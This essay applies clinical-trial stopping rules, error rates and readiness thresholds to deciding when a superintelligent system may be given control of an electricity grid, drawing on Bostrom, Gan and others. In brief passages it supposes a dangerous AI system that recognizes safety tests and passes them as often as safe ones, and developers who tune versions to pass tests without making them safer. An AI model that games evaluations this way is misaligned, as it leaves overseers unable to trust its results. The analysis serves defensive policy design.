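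The acceptable error rate for a trial depends on how many people will live with the result. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, but nobody knows which is which. If 1,000 people have the disease, the fixed-size trial that leaves the fewest on the worse treatment puts about 100 people on each, with roughly an 8% chance of picking the wrong one. If a million people have it, the best trial puts about 685 on each, and the chance of picking the wrong one falls to about 1 in 11,000.

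Critics of these models usually object that nobody knows *N*, since a better treatment may arrive next year. The models also assume that nobody revisits the choice once the trial ends. That assumption is often false in medicine, but it would be true of an irrevocable grant of authority, whose horizon includes everyone who will ever live under the system. The horizon of a revocable grant extends only to the next review, provided the engineers could still take over. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a revocable grant.

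### Why early winners look too good

A trial stopped early for benefit also probably exaggerates that benefit. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that did not. For each treatment, they calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others. If a drug's relative risk were 0.80 in the other trials, a 20% reduction, it would typically be about 0.57 in a stopped trial, a 43% reduction.

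Statisticians replied that such comparisons mislead. Suppose a drug's true effect is to lower blood pressure by 10 points, and many hospitals run the same trial of it. The standard error is 5 points for a full trial and about 7 points at the halfway stage. Each hospital stops halfway if the drug seems to lower blood pressure by at least 17.7 points, which is 2.5 standard errors. About one trial in seven stops, with an average estimated reduction of 21 points. The trials that continue average 9 points, slightly too low because the trials with the largest early estimates are no longer among them. The drug therefore appears more than twice as effective in the stopped trials, although every hospital followed its rule and the drug worked equally well everywhere.

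The average of all these trials, weighted by number of participants, is exactly 10 points, so a reviewer who threw out the stopped trials as unreliable would underestimate the drug's effect. The statisticians are right that the 0.71 does not measure how much stopped trials overstate the drug's effect, since it also reflects the bias in the comparison group. But a doctor who reads about a single stopped trial should still expect the drug to do less than the trial reported.

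The same would apply to a regional pilot of the grid system. If the government ended the pilot early because the system had prevented so many blackouts, it should expect the system to prevent fewer blackouts nationally than the pilot suggested. An exaggerated benefit also makes delay look more harmful than it is, which lowers the standard of proof the government thinks it needs. If several developers ran pilots at once, the first to finish would probably be one of the luckier ones.

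### Bostrom's surgery

The pancreatic cancer result suggests that people in a desperate situation should accept more risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in such a situation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient or add many years of life, but without it the patient will die fairly soon. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death unnecessarily. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

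His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After an unsuccessful launch, everyone would die immediately. If *x* is the chance that the launch is unsuccessful, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

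That figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%. Risk aversion matters less. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and he models this by giving later years less value. With his medium setting for this effect, and no other changes, the 97% cut-off falls only to about 93%.

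#### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the annual death rate is *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after it, the wait that maximizes life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but under two years if it falls by 90% a year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the formula favours launching at once, because waiting would achieve too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Long waits are best when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress.

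Progress might also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom supposes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The system is tested periodically, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80% fails 80% of the time. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. One pass lowers it to about 20%, and three passes lower it to about 9%, even if the system doesn't improve between tests.

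Bostrom concludes that people should then choose a policy that responds to test results rather than a launch date. Such a policy is a stopping rule. But he assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. If dangerous systems recognized the tests and passed as often as safe ones, even a hundred passes would leave the average risk at 50%.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work could move to less careful developers. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ended. A pause could also become permanent, because people might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. A criterion fixed in advance would help with this last problem by committing people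 to go ahead once a system met it. Bostrom thinks that allowing deployment only when a system meets safety standards may be better in theory than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to specify precisely.

### Who consents to the operation

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom's own earlier work did much to persuade people that those lives matter. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider analysis for future work, but Häggström does not think that is enough. He worries that policymakers will take the conclusion without the restriction, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

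In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the restricted view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out. He added that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Critics answered that most people care whether humanity continues, even if they don't value future people as highly as themselves.

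Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the calculation assumes. He thinks the average person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would find the question absurd. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects the effects to roughly cancel out. This reply covers only concern for people already alive.

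The objection about consent is harder to answer. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and bears the risk alone, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than unanimous consent, which he says would amount to a ban. Bostrom's own analysis shows why consent matters. He finds that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, a conflict that average life expectancy hides.

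Maximizing average life expectancy is also an inadequate readiness criterion, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom says the risk in his model could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would pass his test, but few people would call it a success.

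Other critics say that Bostrom neglects alternative ways of extending life. He does model a sharp fall in death rates before the launch, and finds that it would justify a longer pause, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. If ordinary medicine has a good chance of slowing ageing within a few decades, people have less reason to accept a dangerous launch.

### When to stop waiting

A simpler calculation separates the factual part of this dispute from the ethical part. Let *P*(*t*) be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens at time *t*, and let *m* be the yearly rate at which people lose what they care about while they wait. The chance of getting through both the wait and the launch is

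exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*)).

The first factor falls as time passes, and the second rises as the launch becomes safer. Differentiating the product shows that waiting improves the chance as long as

−*P*′(*t*) > *m*(1 − *P*(*t*)).

The left side is how fast waiting reduces the launch risk, and the right side is the rate at which people lose a successful launch by waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which is initially 2 percentage points. If *m* is 1/40, the right side is 0.8/40, or 2 percentage points. The two sides are then equal now, and any later launch is worse because the risk falls by less each year. If *m* is 0.001, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 1%, which takes about 30 years.

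The two values of *m* describe different losses. The first, 1/40, is roughly the yearly death rate of people alive today if they have 40 years left on average. The second, 1/1,000, is an illustrative yearly risk of human extinction from other causes. The table shows what each value implies.

| What people want to preserve | *m* | Chance of success if they launch now | Chance of success if they wait 30 years |
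|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive today | 1/40 | 80% | 47% |
| The survival of humanity | 0.001 | 80% | 96% |

Two people could agree on every fact about the AI system and still disagree about whether to launch it now or in 30 years. Someone who gave equal weight to the two chances of success would wait about six years. Bostrom's formula also counts the years people live before the launch, but in this example that lengthens the first person's wait only from zero to less than a year. More testing could improve our estimate of *P*, but choosing *m* would remain an ethical decision. Whoever writes the stopping rule has to make that decision openly, or it will be hidden in the error rate.

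Disturbingly, the calculation can favor launching now because safety research has stalled. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by only a hundredth of its value each year. Waiting a year then removes half a percentage point of risk, less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting when *m* is 1/40, so the calculation favors launching now. Under this rule, a developer that made no progress on safety would have a stronger case for launching than one that did. A readiness criterion can prevent this by setting a maximum acceptable risk that applies however slow the progress is.

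The calculation also treats the launch as a single irreversible step, so it fits the irrevocable grant of authority better than the revocable one, where a failed year does harm but people can recover and learn from it.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A government could limit how much danger it accepts at any time instead of choosing the best moment to launch. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to incur less than 1% existential risk a month. Independent assessors with access to the companies would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. If two equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.2% and 3%, the average would be 1.6% and the company would have to reduce its risk.

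The group derives the 1% from a worked example. In it, a full-speed race from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Risk limits lower that chance to about 40%, which comes to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. The group calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It also says that the estimates are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors.

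A monthly ceiling also does not limit the total risk. A company that stayed at 1% a month would reach about 11% in a year, and three such companies would together reach about 30%. A government that wanted to keep the total below 5% would have to set a limit for the whole period and divide it among the months.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a government could guarantee a ceiling on risk while also promising that no milestone would arrive more than a year late. The deadline stands for the lead over a foreign rival. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. More capable systems are more dangerous to develop and run, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

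In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without any safety research. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the extra 12. So whatever rule the government adopts, it can keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

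Gan also describes a plan that would keep both promises if safety research were at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The laboratory does only safety research for the first year, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken from the start. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of half, and the laboratory uses the rest for more safety research. At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

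#### Whether to pause early or late

This plan pauses at the start, while Bostrom would pause near the end. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause and finds that starting at once is best if safety research is equally productive throughout, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A later start is clearly better only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early discoveries lose much of their value. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

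The two models differ on the danger during the pause. In Bostrom's, AI causes a catastrophe only if the launch fails, so researchers can study the finished system safely. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous whenever the laboratory runs it. In that model, a pause in the last two months of an 18-month race does more harm than good, because the system is already dangerous and little future risk is left to reduce. Advice to pause late therefore depends on containing the system during the pause. A grid system that ran only in simulation, on computers with no connection to the power stations, might come close to Bostrom's assumption.

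#### Measurements and judgments

Exact results can make these models look better supported than they are. The table separates measurements from judgments and assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of people alive today | 40 years | Rounded from population statistics |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | 1,400 years | Measured death rate of young adults, and a judgment that everyone would come to share it |
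| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Measured trend in training, and an assumption that it continues |
| Length of a full-speed race | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Risk with limits in place | 40% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Acceptable delay | 12 months | Judgment about how soon a rival would catch up |
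| Productivity of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later danger a month at the usual level of effort | Calculated by Gan from the judgments above |
| Extinction risk from other causes | 0.1% a year | Illustration |

Other estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Because he adjusts the ceiling in proportion to the risk, his 57% and 69% figures stay the same whichever estimate is right. But they depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. A government that promised both a ceiling and a deadline would therefore need to say in advance which it would give up if safety research proved too slow.

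When the inputs are this uncertain, a rule that works tolerably well across many possibilities may be better than one that is ideal for a single set of guesses. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a dangerous technology whose deployment nobody can undo. Society can learn about it by using it, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later if bad news arrives. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far deployment may go at each point and changes as people learn more. This result holds whatever the developer wants and however it learns.

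Koh and Sanguanmoo also argue that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and we have learned a great deal from building them. That supports Bostrom's warning about pausing too early. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, and those systems had far less authority than a grid operator has.

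On the grid, a speed limit could let the system run one region in the first year and two more in the second, and the regulator would lower the limit after any serious failure. Each step would expose only part of the country to risk while people learned from it. But the final, irrevocable grant of authority cannot be divided into steps, so a speed limit can only postpone it.

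## Why repeated checks produce false positives

A speed limit that changes as people learn more requires them to check the evidence repeatedly, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for proof. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller suggested that some impressive results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception arose because the experimenters had stopped when the results were favourable. In 1969 Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the size of this effect in a study of a treatment that does nothing, where researchers test all the data so far at regular intervals and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. According to the table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the false positive rate in such a study is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

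Some teaching material overstates the false-positive rate. The EQUATOR Network's *Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, which explains the current standard for reporting trials, gives the rate for five interim analyses as "closer to 19%". LITFL's *Early Stopping of Trials*, a teaching page for intensive-care doctors, has almost the same wording. But 19% is the rate for ten analyses. Even if a final analysis follows the five interim ones, the rate is less than 16%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* correctly gives 14% for four interim analyses and a final one.

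### How the errors add up

Suppose 1,000 trials test useless treatments, and researchers check each trial's results halfway through and at the end. At the halfway check, about 50 trials are significant by chance. If every trial continued regardless, about 50 would also be significant at the end. Only about 17 would be significant both times, so about 83 would be significant at least once. Researchers who stop at the first significant result would announce all 83 as successes, including about 33 that would have lost their significance by the end.

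Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which neither treatment was better. Investigators who applied the 5% threshold at each planned look would have stopped a fifth of the way through and wrongly concluded that one treatment was better. By the end, with about 350 people in each group, the p-value was 0.212. The groups differed by 16 successes both then and when the p-value was 0.042, but 16 is a much smaller share of 350 people than of 143.

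Two unrelated tests would give at least one false positive 9.75% of the time. The rate here is only 8% because the final analysis includes the halfway data, so the two looks tend to agree. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* shows that if equal amounts of data arrive between looks, the correlation between the test statistics at look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*). This is 0.71 for the halfway and final looks of a two-look trial, and 0.95 for the ninth and tenth looks of a longer one, so the tenth look adds less than a percentage point to the error rate.

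The same formula shows why the false-positive rate never levels off. When a study has 100 times as much data as it had at its first look, the original data make up 1% of the total, and the correlation between the two looks is only 0.1. The new look is almost an independent test, with its own chance of error of about 5%. The same is true each time the data grow another hundredfold, so a researcher who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a false positive eventually.

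The law of the iterated logarithm implies that unlimited checks will eventually produce a false positive, even when there is no real effect. The sum of *n* random results typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to √*n*, and the 5% test flags anything beyond 1.96 times that amount. But the sum keeps returning to a distance of about √(2 ln ln *n*) times that amount, which eventually exceeds 1.96 or any other fixed threshold. This can take a very long time, and after 1,000 checks the false-positive rate is still only 53%. Trialists have corrections that hold the total rate at 5%, but a stricter fixed threshold only postpones the error.

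Repeated checks produce fewer false positives for yes-or-no outcomes than for measurements such as blood pressure. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives false-positive rates for studies that compare pairs of subjects and test after every pair. After ten pairs, the rate is 5.5% for yes-or-no outcomes and 19% for measurements, and after 100 pairs it is 23% and 37%. The rates differ because a handful of yes-or-no results can't reach statistical significance. Even if the same treatment won the first five pairs, the p-value would be 0.0625.

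*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeated looks also raise the chance of detecting a real effect. But researchers can get that benefit openly by declaring a higher error rate. In a trial with 80% power at the 5% level, a single final test at the 14% level would have about 91% power. Five uncorrected looks can't have more power than that, though they may end the trial sooner, and they leave readers believing that the error rate is 5%.

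All these rates assume a treatment with no effect. On the electricity grid, the equivalent is a system whose true performance is exactly at the limit of what the government would reject. A far worse system would rarely pass, however often the government checked. Repeated checks are therefore most dangerous when a system is nearly good enough, which is also when its developer has the most reason to ask for another check.

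### Re-reading one system and testing many

If the government checked the regional pilot every month and granted authority at the first significant result, a borderline system would have roughly a 20% chance of passing at some point in the year.

Testing a series of different systems is more likely to produce a false positive than repeatedly checking one. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unready systems, and developers submit ten unready systems whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same calculation applies to a trial with many outcomes. The table compares this chance with that from repeated checks of one borderline system, using the rates in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

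| Number of looks, or of systems | Chance of a false pass: one system, re-read | Chance of a false pass: independent systems, each tested once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Testing successive versions of a model is usually more like testing separate systems than rechecking the evidence about one. Retraining changes how a model behaves, so testers cannot simply pool the results for version 3 with those for version 4, and each version has a largely new chance of passing by luck. The versions are not fully independent, since they share data and methods and may share a flaw that the test reliably catches. Such a shared flaw would bring the chance of a false pass in ten versions below 40%. If an update barely changed the model's behaviour, testers could reasonably combine the old and new results, and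 the lower false-positive rates for rechecking one system would be a better guide.

The chance could also be higher than 40%, because developers learn why each version failed and work on those failures. If this work makes the versions better at passing the test but no safer, each version is more likely than the last to pass wrongly. Suppose the chance of a wrongful pass is 5% for the first version and rises by one percentage point with each new version. The chance that at least one of ten unready versions passes is then 63%.

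Looking repeatedly at several candidates compounds the risk of a false pass. If a government looked five times at the evidence on each of ten independent borderline systems, the chance of at least one false pass would be 78%. *Sequential Analysis* recommends separate corrections in such cases for the number of comparisons and the number of looks.

How much a government should trust a pass also depends on what share of candidates are ready. Suppose ready systems always pass and unready ones pass 5% of the time. If 10% of candidates are ready, about 31% of the systems that pass are unready. If only 1% are ready, the figure is about 83%. Nine failures in a row suggest that a developer's methods rarely produce a ready system. Unless the developer can show what it fixed, a pass by its tenth version deserves less trust than a pass on a first attempt.

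Under the draft criterion for the grid, the pilot restarts whenever the developer changes the system. This prevents the old system's good results from counting towards the new one, but it also gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. A year-long pilot limits how often that can happen, although several developers running pilots in different regions could test ten candidates quickly.

### Whether the reason for stopping matters

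The analysis so far has been frequentist, meaning that it judges a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. Bayesian statisticians instead assign each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data, called a prior, and update it as results come in. Many of them deny that the reason for stopping affects what the data show.

Suppose two teams test the grid system in simulated emergencies to see whether it does better than existing software, which handles half of them. The first team plans to run exactly 12 emergencies, and the second plans to stop at the system's third failure. Both see nine successes and three failures, with the third failure in the twelfth emergency. The first team's one-sided p-value is 0.073 and the second's is 0.033, because a p-value includes the probability of more extreme results that could have occurred, and the two plans allow different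 ones. Only the second team can claim significance at the 5% level, although the system performed identically in both tests.

If θ is the system's true success rate, the probability of nine successes and three failures is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the results and do not depend on θ, so under either plan the data favour a success rate of 75% over one of 50% by a factor of about 4.8. According to the likelihood principle, such comparisons contain everything the data show about θ, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant.

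The best argument for this view is that a plan in someone's head cannot change what happened in the emergencies. If we found out that the second team had lied about its plan, we would learn nothing new about the system. The Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage also saw a practical advantage. In a passage quoted in *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), they wrote that experimenters could collect data until they had proved their point or run out of "time, money or patience". Anscombe called sequential analysis "a hoax" in a 1963 review of a book by Armitage. Iain Chalmers put that remark to Armitage in the interview *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (Armitage, 2013).

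In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published an apparent proof of the likelihood principle from two weaker principles that many frequentists accepted. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015) that the proof is flawed. She also acknowledges that frequentists often admitted their approach seemed to lack a concept of evidence.

The frequentists' best argument is that a researcher who keeps sampling until the result is significant will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. It is hard to see how a result that was bound to occur could count against that hypothesis. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), Mayo responds to the charge that stopping rules are only intentions by arguing that they change a test's ability to expose a false claim, and that the error rate measures this change.

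This argument also applies to Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible. If the true effect is zero and the researcher samples until the result is significant, the Bayesian 95% interval will exclude zero every time.

### What a sceptical prior does

A sceptical prior gives large effects a low probability, so it tempers promising early results. Suppose the prior centres on no effect and carries as much weight as data from 100 patients. After 25 patients, a result two standard errors above zero gives an 81% probability that the treatment helps, compared with 98% under a flat prior. After 400 patients, a result two standard errors above zero gives 96%. A Bayesian with this sceptical prior is therefore cautious about early results without needing to know the stopping rule. But the prior alone doesn't protect against unlimited looks, because enough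 data will outweigh it.

That protection comes from giving the exact null hypothesis a substantial prior probability. If a Bayesian starts with a 50% probability of no effect, reaching 95% confidence in an effect requires data 19 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. When there is no effect, the ratio of these two probabilities averages 1 across studies, even if researchers stop as soon as it reaches 19. It can therefore reach 19 in at most one study in 19, or about 5%, however often researchers check the data. If the null starts at 90%, the ratio has to reach 171, and the chance of ever reaching 95% confidence in a nonexistent effect falls to at most 0.6%.

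These guarantees depend on who chooses the prior. Armitage was not convinced that science would gain from researchers turning vague prior beliefs into numbers, and a developer's beliefs about its own product are likely to be both vague and favourable. DeMets and Lan warn in *Interim Analysis* (1994) that repeated evaluation can increase false claims under frequentist "or other statistical methods".

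The Bayesians have a good case about the two teams, because both teams' emergencies provide the same information about the system. But a government writing a stopping rule has no data yet. It is choosing a procedure to apply to several developers, so it needs to know how often that procedure would give power to an unready system. A Bayesian choosing the rule in advance would also have to consider this, since wrongful approvals are part of the expected harm.

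### When the developer makes the claim

Frequentists and Bayesians would both want a complete record of the tests. The likelihood principle makes the stopping rule irrelevant only if the decision to stop depended on nothing beyond the recorded data. Suppose a developer ends a pilot in September because its private simulations show that the system will struggle in winter storms. The decision to stop is evidence about the system, and a Bayesian who ignored it would be too optimistic. Leaving failed versions out of the report would also mislead both sides. An outsider should therefore log every version before its first test and keep the results of any the developer abandons.

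Frequentists would also want the number and timing of the checks fixed in advance, along with the endpoint. McPherson recommended this to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits the note with making the problem clear to non-statisticians. Bayesians wouldn't need the timetable, but they would want someone other than the developer to set the prior in writing before seeing the results. That prior should give substantial weight to the system being unready, and more weight after each failed version.

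Bayesians and frequentists would still disagree about an honest request for more time. Suppose a pilot ends just short of the pass mark, and the developer publishes all the data and asks for six more months. A Bayesian could add the new data to the old and judge the total. A frequentist would object that developers ask for extensions after narrow failures but not after narrow passes, so the extra time can only turn failures into passes. A government that expects such requests has good reason to decide beforehand whether to allow them. The draft grid criterion should therefore specify that the results be assessed once, at the end of the year, with no extensions, and require the regulator to publish the number of earlier pilots with the verdict.

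## Setting how strong the evidence must be at each check

Trialists can look at their results more than once and still hold the overall false-positive rate at 5% if they require stronger evidence to stop. The evidence needed to stop at a given look is called the boundary. Statisticians usually state it as a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A single final test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. With several looks, the boundary must be higher than that at some or all of them, and trialists can divide the extra strictness among the looks in different ways.

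### Three classic boundaries

The best-known boundaries date from the 1970s and are named after the statisticians who proposed them. The table gives the z-scores for five equally spaced looks, with two-sided p-values in parentheses. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) lists the thresholds for the first two boundaries, and *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) lists those for the third.

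| Look | Share of planned data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.00 (0.003) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.001) | 3.00 (0.003) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.009) | 3.00 (0.003) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.00 (0.003) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.99 (0.047) |

Pocock's boundary is the same z-score at every look. It gives a trial the best chance of stopping at the first look if the treatment works very well, and Dworkin and colleagues suggest it for treatments likely to have a large effect that shows early. But a trial that reaches a z-score of 2.2 at its last look fails under this boundary, although it would have passed with no interim looks.

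O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the threshold at look *k* of five is about 2.04 × √(5/*k*). Early results warrant distrust because they come from few patients and vary widely. The interim looks raise the final threshold only slightly, to 2.04 from the 1.96 used without them.

Haybittle and Peto's boundary is the simplest to explain. It requires a z-score of 3 at every interim look and uses almost the ordinary test at the end. In the version Ciolino and colleagues describe, the interim threshold is a p-value of 0.001 and the final threshold stays at 0.05. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives the example of investigators who did not adjust their final p-values because they had used this boundary.

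Suppose a blood-pressure trial will have a standard error of 5 points when it is complete. At the first of five looks, the standard error is about 11 points. The trial would stop there only if the drug lowered blood pressure by at least 27 points under Pocock's boundary, 34 under Haybittle and Peto's, or 51 under O'Brien and Fleming's. At the last look, the figures are about 12, 10 and 10. Few drugs lower blood pressure by 51 points, so a trial with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary will almost never stop at its first look.

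Stallard and colleagues translate the boundaries into Bayesian terms. Pocock's boundary is equivalent to starting from a flat prior and requiring the same level of confidence at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary nearly matches the prior of someone who expects the treatment to do slight harm, and who is as sure of this as if they had already seen twice the data the trial will collect. Stallard and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone with so negative an opinion of a treatment running a trial of it, and they advise careful thought before using the boundary. That warning is fair in medicine, but a regulator judging whether a superintelligent system is ready for power might hold such an opinion of the system, and would then have a Bayesian reason to choose this boundary.

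### Spending the error rate

The classic boundaries assume a fixed number of looks, and Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's also assume equal spacing. Real committees meet when their members are free and the data are clean. In 1983 the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, known as alpha spending after the Greek letter α, the usual symbol for the false-positive rate. The designers treat the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, they choose a function α\*(*t*) that fixes how much of the budget the trial may have spent by the time it has collected a fraction *t* of its information. The function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is

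α\*(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*/√*t*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided budget of 5%. The function that approximates Pocock's is

α\*(*t*) = α ln[1 + (*e* − 1)*t*].

Both start at zero and reach 5% when *t* is 1. Halfway through, the first has spent 0.56% and the second 3.1%.

At each look, a statistician works out how much of the budget has become available since the previous look and finds the threshold that spends exactly that amount. Suppose a trial using the first function has one interim look, at the halfway point. The trial may spend 0.56% there, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of 2.77. The remaining 4.4% gives a final threshold of about 1.98. If the committee meets late, when 53% of the information is in, the trial spends 0.71% and the interim threshold falls to 2.69. The overall error rate stays at 5%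 provided the results did not influence the date of the meeting, so it is no longer guaranteed if a sponsor calls an extra look because the data seem promising.

The method depends on the information fraction *t*, which is the information collected so far divided by the information the trial will have at its end. Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, define information as 1 divided by the variance of the estimated effect, so a more precise estimate contains more information. Trialists usually approximate *t* by counting patients. In trials that measure survival, they count deaths or other events instead, because a patient who has not yet had an event adds little information.

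### Stopping for harm

Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a trial wrongly stops for benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to everyone with the disease. If it wrongly stops for harm, the participants return to usual care and a drug that wasn't yet available is abandoned. A company also doesn't have to prove that its new drug is worse than a placebo before giving up on it. Dworkin and colleagues show that a trial with boundaries for both unlikely benefit and demonstrated harm would reach the first well before the second. They add that formal safety rules are hard to write, because so many things can go wrong, and that much depends on the committee's clinical judgement.

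Some trials do use equal boundaries for harm and benefit. The protocol of *CONFIRM*, a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab in patients with relapsed mesothelioma, sets a p-value of 0.001 for both. The investigators wanted either result to be convincing enough for other doctors to change their practice. Equal boundaries make most sense when a treatment is already in use, as in CAST. According to Ortega-Villa and colleagues, only strong evidence could convince doctors that the drugs in that trial were harmful.

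In the grid pilot, a false alarm returns the controls to engineers who ran the grid before, so the harm boundary can be loose. The draft criterion already sets an extremely loose one, under which a single falsified record fails the system. But after ten good years of automatic control, people might demand proof as strong as CAST's before they removed the system. A government should therefore write the loose boundary into the original grant, while the engineers are still the normal operators.

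### Stopping for futility

Investigators can decide whether a trial is futile by calculating its conditional power, the probability that it will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come. Ortega-Villa and colleagues give the formula

conditional power = Φ{[*z*√*t* + θ(1 − *t*) − 1.96]/√(1 − *t*)},

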